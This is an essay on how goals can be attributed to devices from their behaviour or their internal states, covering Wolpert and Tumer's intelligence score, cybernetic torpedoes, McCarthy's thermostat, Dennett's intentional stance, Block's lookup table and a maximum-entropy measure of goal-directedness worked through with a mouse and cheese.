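In a deterministic system, the actual past leads to exactly one state at time 0, so every alternative history with the same past breaks the system's laws at that moment. Wolpert and Tumer accept this and presume that the utilities are the same as they would be if the node had always had slightly different internal parameters that made no difference to anything that matters until time 0. They keep the past fixed because otherwise events that were already over could raise or lower the node's score.

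They call this quantity "intelligence", but it rates only one node, at one time, by one utility function, and does not measure general ability. It also does not reflect why the node succeeded, and they dismiss the difference between "innate sophistication" and "dumb luck" as specious for their purposes.

The score solves the problem with units. Suppose four options have utilities of 10, 7, 7 and 2, and each has a weight of 1/4. Their scores are 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4. Squaring the utilities gives 100, 49, 49 and 4 but leaves the scores unchanged. All the equivalent functions in a family therefore give the same scores. As long as every option has some weight, the scores rank the options in the same order as the original utilities, so the scoring function also belongs to the family. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a way of normalising utility functions.

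The score also generalises the Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. If the measure covers all the actions open to each player, the players are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when each scores 1 on its own utility function. Scores below 1 describe players who fall short of this ideal, without any theory of why.

### Designing rewards for 168 bar-goers

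Wolpert and Tumer need two more definitions to use the score in design. A system is factored if any change to one node's state at time 0 that raises that node's personal utility also raises the world utility, and any change that lowers one lowers the other. In a factored system, the same alternatives count as "no better" under both functions, so a node's score on its personal utility equals its score on the world utility. This theorem holds for any learning algorithm because the proof does not depend on which one is used.

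The easiest way to make a system factored is to give every node the world utility. In a large system, however, this is very hard to learn from. If one of a thousand nodes improves, its effect on the world utility will probably be lost among the effects of the other 999. The *learnability* of a utility function measures this by comparing how much the function varies when the node's own state changes with how much it varies when the other nodes' states change. A system generally cannot be perfectly factored and have perfect learnability.

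Their compromise is the "wonderful life utility", named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. A node's utility is the world utility of the actual history minus that of an edited history, in which the designer has set everything the node affects to a fixed value, such as zero. The node cannot influence the subtracted term, so the system stays factored, and the subtraction removes much of the noise from the other nodes. The designer doesn't have to work out how the other nodes would have behaved without this one, because the edited history need not obey the system's laws.

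They tested this on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with *y* visitors is worth *y*e^(−y/6), which rises to about 2.2 at six visitors and then falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. The world utility is the total over all nights and weeks. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night and, after each visit, moves that night's estimate towards the reward it received. It chooses nights at random, favouring high estimates more strongly over time. The experimenters kept the learning rule and settings the same and changed only the reward, comparing three versions: an equal share of the value of the agent's night, the value of the whole week, and the wonderful life reward, which is the value of the week minus what it would have been if the agent had stayed at home.

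With the wonderful life reward, the agents reached the best possible arrangement, in which six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh. With the value of the whole week as the reward, they took 6,500 weeks to converge, more than 30 times as long as with the wonderful life reward. With equal shares, performance was poor and got worse as the agents learned. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, report that the average weekly value at week 2,000 was 13.05 with the wonderful life reward, 6.01 with the whole-week reward and 3.25 with equal shares.

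The intelligence score helps to explain the failure of equal shares. An agent's share on a night with *y* visitors is e^(−y/6), which is always larger on an emptier night, so the agents spread out evenly, with 24 on each night. In a single week, with the seven nights given equal weight, an agent that moved to another night would be one of 25 visitors, and its share would fall from 0.018 to 0.016. Staying is therefore its best option by its own utility, and it scores 1. But moving would have raised the value of the whole week by about 0.006, because the night it left would gain slightly more value than the night it joined would lose. By the world utility, staying is the worst of the seven options, and the agent scores 1/7. We can calculate both scores without knowing how the agents learn.

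### Who changed the goal in week 500?

In the bar problem, the designers could safely assume that an agent's choice of night directly affected only that agent. This assumption is false in another of Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, where some agents are leaders, each with two followers who have to attend on the night their leader picks. To calculate a leader's wonderful life reward correctly, the designer has to remove the followers' choices as well as the leader's own.

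Suppose there are only two nights, 0 and 1. The world utility is 1 if a leader and its followers all attend on night 1, and 0 if they all attend on night 0. It is also defined for combinations that can never happen, and we can set it to 2 for the case where the followers attend on night 1 and the leader on night 0. If the designer removes only the leader's choice, by setting it to 0, the leader's reward is 1 − 2 = −1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0. The leader will therefore learn to pick night 0, the wrong night.

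In the full experiment, each agent began with a random guess about whom it influenced. The experimenters had chosen the values to make wrong guesses as harmful as possible, and performance declined. At week 500, an outside program identified which agents' attendance had been most closely correlated and used this to correct the guesses, which changed the rewards. The system then quickly converged to the best possible performance.

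The question of whether the leaders got a new goal in week 500 resembles one raised by the corridor program, where a stored number could either encode a utility function or serve as an input to a fixed one. Wolpert and Tumer connect that ambiguity to the question of where the system ends. If the outside program is not part of the system, it replaced each leader's private utility with a different one. If it is part of the system, each leader can have had the same utility all along, "my contribution, given the list of agents I influence", and only the list changed. An engineer has to separate what the system does under its own laws from what somebody did to it, so what she should conclude from her records depends partly on where she draws the boundary.

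### Four options and twenty-four rankings

The experiments used the score to rate nodes by utility functions that the designers already had. Could an observer instead use the score to discover a device's goal?

Suppose a device has four options, A, B, C and D, each with a weight of 1/4, and takes A. There are 24 ways to rank the options without ties. The device scores 1 on the six rankings that put A first, 3/4 on the six that put A second, 1/2 on the six that put A third and 1/4 on the six that put A last. The observer can reject 18 rankings as less than perfect fits, but cannot use the score to choose among the other six. If A is unavailable the next day and the device takes C, it scores 1 on both days under only two of those six, assuming the same ranking applies on both days.

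Allowing ties makes the problem worse. A is then first or joint first in 26 of the 75 possible rankings. One of the 26 ranks all four options equally, as does any utility function whose value the device cannot affect, such as the number of goals scored in a football match in another country. Nothing a lift does changes that number, so no alternative is better and the lift gets the maximum score of 1 for producing goals.

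The obvious repair is to stop counting ties. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, notes that this rule is also valid. The lift then scores 0 on the football match, as it should. But the device that took A now scores only 3/4 on the six rankings that put A first, because A ties with itself. Those six rankings also still get the same score as one another. With a finite list of options, a Nash equilibrium would also no longer give every player a score of 1.

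### Choosing the alternatives

So far, all four options have had equal weight. Suppose the device takes A, but *U* ranks B higher and the other two lower. With equal weights, the device scores 3/4. If B has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it scores 0.3. If we leave B out, it scores 1. Wolpert acknowledges that the percentile score depends on an arbitrary choice of measure, which here is the choice of weights.

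Leaving an option out is sometimes defensible. Wolpert and Tumer suggest limiting the alternatives to the actions that a player "actively considers". If every player then scores 1, the result is what they call an effective Nash equilibrium. This limit is reasonable, since we don't usually blame a chess player for missing a move that nobody at her level would see. But what a device considers is a fact about its internal state, so a behaviourist who uses this version must either examine that state or stipulate what the device considers.

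Equal weights cause a different problem if we apply the formula literally, because it compares states, and a computer's state includes every bit of the program it is running. Nearly all the alternative patterns of bits are gibberish that would leave the lift standing still. A terrible program that stops at every floor would beat almost all of them on waiting time and score close to 1. To get an informative score, someone would have to choose a narrower group for comparison, perhaps the programs that a competent engineer might have written.

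The result also depends on where the device ends. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a computational device could be just the processor, or the processor and its main memory, or both of these and an external disc. Suppose a lift's processor decides whether to go up or down, while a disc stores a setting that makes the doors fast or slow. The lift goes up with slow doors, and passengers wait 30 seconds on average. The other combinations would have given these waits:

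| | Fast doors | Slow doors |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 20 seconds | 30 seconds (actual) |
| Down | 25 seconds | 45 seconds |

If the device is only the processor, the doors are part of its circumstances. Its one alternative was to go down with slow doors, which was no better, so it scores 1. If the device includes the disc, two of the four combinations are no better than the actual one, so it scores 1/2. Whether the device has a private utility can also depend on where the boundary is drawn, since the subroutine that evaluates histories might be on the disc.

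A single machine can also contain several nodes. In the packet-routing experiments in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank defined a node as a router paired with one final destination for its traffic, so the same router counted as several nodes. Their learning system used only local information, yet it came 36 per cent closer to the best possible performance than routers that had the traffic loads for the whole network and sent each packet by the quickest path. This result is a good reason to design the network around such pairs, but it does not show that each pair is a separate thing with its own goal.

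The boundary also matters for knowledge. The things a device observes are almost always outside it, so Wolpert and Tumer treat its knowledge of them as a connection between its state and theirs, created by past events. When we vary the device's state, we could accidentally vary its memories too, and compare a lift that has correct information about where the passengers are with imaginary lifts that have false information. The real lift would then score better merely because its information is correct. Wolpert and Tumer therefore allow the measure to include only alternatives consistent with the actual state of the outside world.

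### What a learner is "actually trying to maximize"

Wolpert and Tumer's wording is not always behaviourist. An incompetent learner, they write, may "by luck" score higher on some personal utility than on the different private utility "that it's actually trying to maximize". For example, a lift program designed to keep waits short might learn so badly that it mostly leaves the lift standing still, which saves a lot of electricity. If its goal were whatever it scores best on, its goal would be to save electricity, and there would be no further fact about what it was *actually* trying to do. The phrase "actually trying to maximize" makes sense if it means something like "has in its variables because its designers put it there", which is a claim about the program's internal state and its history.

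The best reply is that the theorems require only a score for a given utility function, not knowledge of which function a device is pursuing. We can rate a chess move by how much it helps White to win, or to lose, without asking what the player wants. Likewise, the theorem that a node in a factored system has equal scores on its personal utility and the world utility is true whether the node is a learning program, a person or a broken lift. Because the theorems cover every utility function, they still hold when a device scores 1 on six of them.

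This reply convincingly defends the theorems, but it also means that the score alone is not a behaviourist account of goals. Such an account would need the further claim that a device's goal is whatever it scores highly on, and the four-option example is a serious objection to that claim.

In practice, Wolpert and Tumer still use private utilities. Once they have found a suitable personal utility, they usually install it in the learner as its private utility, and they call it a crucial assumption that the learning algorithm is good enough to score highly on it. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari do the same in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, where the problem is to pack items into as few bins as possible and a learning program chooses the bin for each item. With 20 items, programs that received a wonderful life reward were using 3.3 bins on average after 200 steps,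 while programs that all received the global result were using 7.8. The installed reward clearly made a large difference, but these designers start with a utility function and build a device to pursue it, whereas the engineer with the undocumented lift program has to work backwards from the device.

Wolpert's later chapter is more careful about the wording. It describes systems whose components "can be viewed as though they were agents", and puts "trying" in quotation marks. Formally, it relates only an agent's behaviour to the utility it is "trying" to maximise, and assumes nothing about what goes on "under the hood". This wording suits examples such as spin glasses, a type of disordered magnetic system. If the world utility is minus the total energy, then at equilibrium each spin points in the direction that is best given all the others, and every spin scores 1. This holds although nobody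 gave the spins a goal, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that they have one. The chapter separately mentions machine learning algorithms that are "overtly trying to maximize their private utilities", so a distinction between those algorithms and the spins remains.

Wolpert still needs an assumption about learners, because a designer has to predict which private utility an agent will do well on. He cites proofs that no universal rule can predict this without assumptions about the learning algorithm, and chooses an assumption he considers as weak as possible. Roughly, if the agent's information separates the likely payoffs of two moves more clearly, the agent becomes more likely to make the better move. A learning algorithm that is badly suited to its problem can violate this. The payoffs are values of the agent's private utility, so a designer who wants to predict behaviour as well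 as score it needs that notion again.

When somebody else built the device, "viewed as though" allows many possible goals. We can view the device that took A as though it were maximising any of the six rankings that put A first, and the definition of the score doesn't favour any one of them.

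## The torpedo, the thermostat and the chess program

Sixty years before Wolpert wrote "viewed as though", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They were a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, and their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Philosophers then argued for decades about how broadly to read "may be interpreted", using examples that included a torpedo, a thermostat and a chess program.

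### A torpedo that steers by sound

The 1943 paper describes an object only by how it affects its surroundings and how they affect it, regardless of how it is built. The paper then sorts behaviour with a series of questions, each of which applies only if the previous answer was yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active: a cat running | Passive: a stone in flight after someone throws it |
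| May we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a person lifting a glass to drink | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Teleological: a target-seeking torpedo | Non-teleological: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does it aim at where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat cutting off a running mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

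Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, which they call "intrinsically purposeful", that condition is contact with a ship. A clock has no purpose of its own in this sense, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition. A gun has no purpose of its own either, since people can fire it at random.

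The correction on the way is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side and measures the angle between its heading and a ship's noise once a second. If it is 20 degrees off and turns back by half the error each time, the error falls to 10 degrees and then to 5. If it turns back by two and a half times the error, it swings to 30 degrees on the other side, then 45 on the first side, then 67.5 on the other, and misses. The 1943 paper describes the same overshooting in a machine that follows a light. It compares the machine to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

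In *Organisms as Agents*, a close reading of the paper, Nahas (2025) stresses that the paper defines even feedback by externally observable inputs and outputs. Two torpedoes with different wiring but the same responses therefore have the same purpose. The paper is less behaviourist about people. It calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation, because someone who lifts a glass selects the purpose and the muscles follow. It therefore justifies talking about purpose at all by appealing to something inside us, but sets this aside when discussing machines.

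In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked almost every definition in the paper. He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a static object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the paper never explains "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. A torpedo that misses, runs down and sinks ends up in a definite spatial relation to some rock on the seabed, and the word "correlation" does not rule out that rock as its goal. Nobody believes the rock was the goal, but perhaps only because we know what torpedoes are for. Taylor suspected that we cannot identify the goal of an inanimate object without implicitly relying on human purposes.

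Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. They had a good answer to the suspicion that a machine's purpose is just a copy of its designer's, which is that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. But Nahas points out that they also widened their classification to admit passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. This makes the definition more consistent, but it also gives purposes to many more things. Taylor's own alternative required a desire for something in the future and a belief, perhaps a tacit one, that the behaviour would help to bring it about, so a torpedo would need desires and beliefs to have a purpose.

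### Missing ships and multiple goals

Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, raised two difficulties that better wording would not remove. One is that the goal object may not exist. People have searched for the fountain of youth, and a torpedo can circle in an empty sea until its battery runs down. If the torpedo's purpose is a final relation between it and a ship, there has to be a ship. Defining its purpose as a relation to whatever object it ends up near would make the rock its purpose again.

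The other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) discusses at length Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when nothing comes out. Its crouching is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with the goal of catching a bird. The same problem arises with the torpedo, even when it hits a ship. Its goal might be to hit the ship, to reach the loudest noise or to keep the sound equally loud at its two microphones. In an ordinary attack, all three goals require the same turns of the rudder.

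The natural reply to both difficulties is to consider what the device would have done in other circumstances. The torpedo in the empty sea was searching for a ship because it would have turned towards any ship that came within range. Later theorists such as Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed the behavioural side of this idea. In their terms, behaviour is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances.

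Tugby argues that this reply runs into the problems philosophers met when they tried to define fragility as "would break if struck". Suppose a safety switch would cut the torpedo's motor the moment a ship came within range. The torpedo would then not turn towards the ship, although it seems natural to say that it was searching for one until the switch operated. We can try to exclude such cases by requiring that the torpedo's inner workings stay the same, but a strong current could also stop it without changing them. If we exclude everything that could prevent the torpedo from reaching a ship, we are left with the claim that it would reach one unless something stopped it, which is trivially true of a drifting log. Tugby thinks these failures give us reason to consider treating goal-directedness as a real property that we cannot reduce to a list of hypothetical behaviours.

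Some of this trouble disappears if we ask only for the torpedo's policy, which gives a response to every sequence of sounds and needs no clause about obstacles in the water. Whether the safety switch changes the policy depends on whether we count it as part of the torpedo, which is the question about boundaries from the previous section. But we cannot tell from a complete policy which outcome the responses are for. Scheffler notes that the cat crouching at the mousehole would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but we do not conclude that it was crouching there to get cream.

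During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noise-makers called Foxers behind them, because German acoustic torpedoes would steer towards the louder sound. The Foxer seems to be a good test of whether a torpedo's goal is to reach noise or to reach a ship. A torpedo that turns towards a Foxer and away from the ship is apparently trying to reach noise, but one could also say that it is trying to reach the ship and has mistaken the Foxer for it. The rudder turns the same way in either case, so we cannot settle what the torpedo is after without also settling what, if anything, it takes the noise to be.

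### The thermostat's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe both beliefs and wants to machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) calls such an ascription *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is organised, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it.

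McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, which can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Its one goal is for the room to be all right. We should not add that it believes it is a thermostat or worries about the heating bill, because nothing in its operation corresponds to those thoughts. McCarthy considers the ascription legitimate but admits that it isn't useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without it. He discusses the thermostat because such an easy case makes it clearer what we are doing when we ascribe a belief. Ascriptions are most useful when our knowledge of a machine's structure is very incomplete, as the engineer's is with the lifts.

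Even in a thermostat, though, the distinction between beliefs and wants corresponds to a physical one, between the sensor reading and the dial setting. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees and the heating is off. Someone may have turned the dial down from 20 to 15, or a lamp may have warmed the sensor to 21 while the dial stayed at 20. We would naturally say that the thermostat has a new goal in the first case and a false belief in the second. We could not tell the two cases apart from a log of when the heating went on and off, but we could by moving the lamp, because the heating would then come on only if the belief was false.

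McCarthy ties such ascriptions to a machine's internal state, so he is not a behaviourist about them. He says they are sometimes necessary to express what we know about that state, and his proposed definitions match internal states to sentences. We then judge the matching as a whole, by whether the beliefs respond sensibly to what the machine observes and whether the machine does what should achieve its goals, given its beliefs. Pairing the thermostat's "heating on" state with "the room is too hot" would be a bad matching, however well we explained the rest of its behaviour, because the thermostat would acquire that belief whenever the air around it was cold.

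Many people think that this ascribes goals and beliefs to too many things. Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this fact is false. Even someone less confident than Searle about thermostats might worry about where the ascriptions will stop. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is clearly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which clearly is not. Yet a pendulum comes to rest at the same point from either side, and returns there if someone pushes it away. It therefore looks at least as goal-directed as the torpedo by the definitions of plasticity and persistence.

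We can exclude the pendulum, but it is hard to do so from its behaviour alone. Nagel required that the parts of a goal-directed system be able to vary independently. A thermostat meets this condition because we can cut the wire between its sensor and its furnace, whereas a pendulum's position has no such separable link to the force that pulls it back. This also explains why a thermostat can misread the room's temperature, while a pendulum has no reading of its position to get wrong. I find this difference convincing, but it concerns how the two devices are organised inside. Bedau instead looks for the difference in value, which would require us to know what is good or bad for a device before we could say what its goal is.

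### The program that brought its queen out early

Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess-playing computer as his example. We can predict the computer's next move from the *physical stance* by working out what its circuits will do, although this would take far too long. We can take the *design stance* and predict the move from the program, assuming that the machine runs it correctly. Or we can take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given what it can detect, and what it ought to want given what it is for, then predict that it will do what serves those wants if those beliefs are true. We don't need to know any of its code to predict that it will take our queen if its bishop can do so safely.

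Dennett's best-known example against the internal account comes from his review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). A designer of chess programs complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from everything else the program did.

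Such a program is easy to build. Suppose a program playing White counts, for each possible move, how many moves White would have next if Black did nothing, and then plays the move with the highest count. Both sides begin by advancing the pawn in front of the king two squares. Most human players would now bring out the king's knight, which leaves White with 27 possible moves. Two queen moves, one of them to the edge of the board, leave 39, and the most White can get without moving the queen is 38. So the program brings out its queen on the second move, although nothing in its code singles out the queen or the early part of the game.

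If an internal account requires a goal to be written down somewhere, then neither program has the goal of getting its queen out. That is awkward, because attributing this goal predicts the program's moves in new games, and predicting behaviour is a large part of why we attribute goals. Saying that the goal is there "implicitly" does not help. Every regularity in a program's behaviour results from its internal workings, so if that is enough for an implicit goal, anything that has a goal on the behaviourist account also has one on the internal account.

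Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He is a realist about beliefs and desires, which he takes to be real states inside a thinker that cause its behaviour. To have one is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation that carries its content. His slogan was "no intentional causation without explicit representation". He does not think a machine must explicitly represent every rule it follows, but it must explicitly represent whatever its computations operate on, such as the positions on the board. On this view, if the program never consults a rule about queens, the thought that it had better get its queen out never occurs in it, and the designer's remark was only a convenient summary of what the program tends to do.

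Fodor gives a further reason for wanting more than a summary. The psychologist Green reports his complaint that a theory of mental states has no explanatory value if it requires only that they map inputs on to outputs. "It brought its queen out because it wants its queen out early" comes close to this. "It brought its queen out because that gave it 39 moves" is a much better explanation. It also predicts exceptions, with the queen staying at home when another move would give White more options.

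I think this reply succeeds for the counting program, but it leaves Fodor with a problem about the program's other goal. The program stores the board and the number 39, but not the claim that more moves are *better*. That preference is built into the instruction to choose the highest count, and Fodor allows a machine to follow an instruction without representing it. A realist who insists that goals must be explicit should therefore say that the program doesn't have the goal of getting more moves either. A realist who counts an instruction as a goal can keep "more moves" and drop "queen out early", because changing the instruction changes the play in just the way we would expect if it were a goal. So the queen example is a good argument against requiring an explicit sentence for every goal, but a weaker one against the broader internal account, on which a goal can also be something that the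 device computes.

### A table with every move in it

Suppose we now copy the counting program into a table that lists the move the program would make in each position that could arise. A very simple machine looks up the position and plays the move. Claude Shannon considered such a dictionary in 1950, in one of the first papers on computer chess, and estimated that it would need about 10⁴³ entries. Chess players consult smaller tables that cover practically every position with seven pieces or fewer.

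Ned Block used this kind of machine to argue against behaviourism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its conversation is as sensible as a person's, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it, and not only on what the machine does or would do.

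The argument seems to transfer to goals. The table and the counting program have the same policy, so they get the same score on every utility function that depends only on how they play. On the behaviourist account, they therefore have the same goals. But the table doesn't count anything or compare moves, and it is hard to see what about it would amount to preferring 39 options to 27. The fact that the program would have played differently in a different position doesn't distinguish the two, because the table would have as well.

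Dennett answers in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that nobody could build the conversation machine. The number of possible conversations grows so quickly with their length that any machine that kept up its side would have to do something cleverer than look up lines. Stuart Shieber makes this argument more exact in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), showing that even a short conversation is enough to rule out any table that could fit into the universe. This is a good defence of behaviour as *evidence*. An engineer who sees a program play well in millions of new positions can be quite sure that it isn't reading from a list.

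It is a worse defence of the claim that having a goal consists in behaviour. Block had anticipated it. He wrote that one could amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponentially large search, but the amended definition puts a condition on how the machine works inside. A behaviourist who accepts it concedes Block's main point. The alternative is to say that the table has the goal too.

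Attributing a goal to a lookup table is less absurd than attributing intelligence to one. We could build the sound-seeking torpedo with a lookup table of three entries: if the left microphone is louder, turn left; if the right one is louder, turn right; if they are equal, go straight. Hardly anyone who thought the torpedo was trying to reach the noise would change their mind on learning this. Someone who thinks that tables cannot have goals should say the same about this torpedo, and probably about the thermostat, as Fodor happily would. But people who accept that torpedoes can have purposes need some other explanation of what is wrong with the chess table. Perhaps we expect a chess player, unlike a torpedo, to compare its possible moves, and feel cheated when it doesn't.

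### How Dennett differs from the behaviourist

Dennett's position differs from the behaviourist account of goals in several ways, though readers often take him for a behaviourist and he sounds like one when he discusses chess. In *True Believers* (1981) he says that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, a definition that leaves out how the system works inside.

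Most importantly, Dennett ascribes inner states. He ascribes beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts anything without the other. When the torpedo turns away from a ship and towards a Foxer, that may be the worst option it had if we measure only how close it gets to a ship, and it gets a low score. If we measure only how close it gets to the loudest noise, it scores 1. A behaviourist who has only this one turn to go on will say that the torpedo's goal is noise. Dennett can also consider the hypothesis that it wants to reach the ship and believes that the Foxer is one. If the torpedo also had a camera, and abandoned a Foxer as soon as it came into view, that hypothesis would predict its course much better than the goal of noise would.

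We ascribe beliefs and wants to a device on the basis of its behaviour and its circumstances. What it ought to believe depends on what its sensors have been exposed to, and what it ought to want depends on its needs or on what it is for, neither of which appears in a list of its movements. So Dennett can treat the lamp beside the thermostat as a reason for ascribing a false belief, without first finding the part of the thermostat that represents the temperature. He also doesn't try to translate "it wants the room to be warm" into a list of movements, because the same want can lead to almost any movement if the beliefs are strange enough. Scheffler's cat was so hard to define for the same reason.

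The behaviourist can reply that, given the whole policy, the two accounts will usually agree. The torpedo with a camera will score well on reaching ships across many situations, including those with Foxers. This reply seems right for many simple devices. But we cannot tell from the scores which failures are mistakes and which show that we have attributed the wrong goal. A repairer needs to know that before deciding whether to move the lamp or turn the dial.

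How real these inner states are supposed to be is a harder question. *Goal attributions in biology* asks whether statements that attribute goals to living things are literally true, an anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic. Dennett denied that he had to choose between truth and usefulness. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he said he had made a tactical error in calling his view instrumentalism, the position that beliefs and desires are only convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that behaviour has an objective pattern whenever it can be predicted from a description shorter than a full record of its details. An observer who worked from physics alone and never noticed that the chess program protects its king would miss something real about it. Fodor thinks that such a pattern needs a separate internal cause matching each belief and desire, but Dennett meant the queen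 example to show that it does not.

Dennett also accepts that the pattern may fit several interpretations equally well. A thermostat's switch would regulate the level of a water tank just as well if a float replaced the temperature sensor and a valve replaced the furnace, so little about the switch makes it about temperature. Dennett suggests connecting the thermostat to more of the world. If it can also see people shivering, check the oil tank and order more fuel, fewer other interpretations will fit. He thinks such a system differs from a person only in degree. On this view, the simple thermostat has a goal only in a minimal sense because so little depends on it, and a device's goal becomes more definite as the device gains more ways to pursue it and to detect failure. Researchers have since based numerical measures of goal-directedness on the intentional stance, but Dennett offered no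 rule for how much prediction is enough.

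## A mouse and a piece of cheese

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. An experimenter puts a piece of cheese at the left or right end, with equal probability. The mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time and to the other end the rest of the time. On Dennett's view, we can treat the mouse as wanting the cheese if doing so helps us predict where it will go. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a way to measure how much this helps prediction. This mouse scores 0.19, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

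The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends only on the mouse's policy and the effects of its moves, so a clockwork mouse that looked up its moves in a table would get the same score as a live mouse with the same policy.

### How to get 0.19

The analyst starts with a causal model that has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. She picks the mouse's move as the decision to explain and, as a candidate goal, a utility function that is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

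She then has to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A model in which it always goes to the cheese would give zero probability to something the mouse does one time in five. MacDermott and colleagues allow imperfect agents to have goals, so they build a model for each average utility a mouse could achieve. Each model uses the most random policy that achieves that utility, with randomness measured by entropy. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For example, an average utility of 0.6 means getting the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A mouse could do that by always succeeding on the right and succeeding 60 per cent of the time on the left, but the most random way is to succeed 80 per cent of the time on both sides.

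In all these models, the probability of a move is proportional to e^(βu), where *u* is the move's expected utility and β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, both moves are equally likely. As β grows, the mouse becomes more likely to go to the cheese, and if β is negative, it is more likely to go the other way. The 80 per cent model has β = log 2.

Finally, she checks how well each model predicts the real mouse, keeps the best one, and subtracts what a coin toss would have achieved:

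score = max over *m* of E[ log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ]

Here *s* is the position of the cheese, *d* is the mouse's move, *n* is the number of moves available, and *m* ranges over the models. E is an average over what the mouse actually does, and the logarithms are natural. If there are several decisions, she adds their terms.

The best model for our mouse is the 80 per cent one. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gets log 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If a mouse always finds the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty. Its average log probability is log 1, or 0, so the score is 0.69.

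MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If our mouse makes ten moves and eight are towards the cheese, that record is about 7 times as probable under the 80 per cent model as under coin tossing. If all ten are towards the cheese, the record is 1,024 times as probable under the perfect model as under coin tossing.

A mouse that always turns right is completely predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese. It gets the cheese half the time, and no model of a cheese-seeker predicts its turns better than a coin toss does. If the candidate goal is instead being at the right-hand end, this mouse scores 0.69 and the mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.

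### The mouse that avoids cheese

Doubling the utilities, from 1 to 2 for getting the cheese and from −1 to −2 for missing it, shouldn't change the score, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Their method adapts Brian Ziebart's older maximum causal entropy framework, which researchers use to infer rewards from behaviour. If we put a utility function into the older formula, β stays at 1. The average log probability for a perfect mouse is then −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, even though the mouse's behaviour and goal are the same. Searching over β removes the problem, because halving β cancels the doubling.

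The score provably lies between 0 and the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of moves available at each decision. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and a mouse that follows a uniquely best policy scores the maximum. With two moves to choose from, the maximum is 0.69 for one decision and 6.9 for ten in a row. We can therefore compare a score from a short corridor with one from a large maze only if we account for the maze offering more chances to collect evidence.

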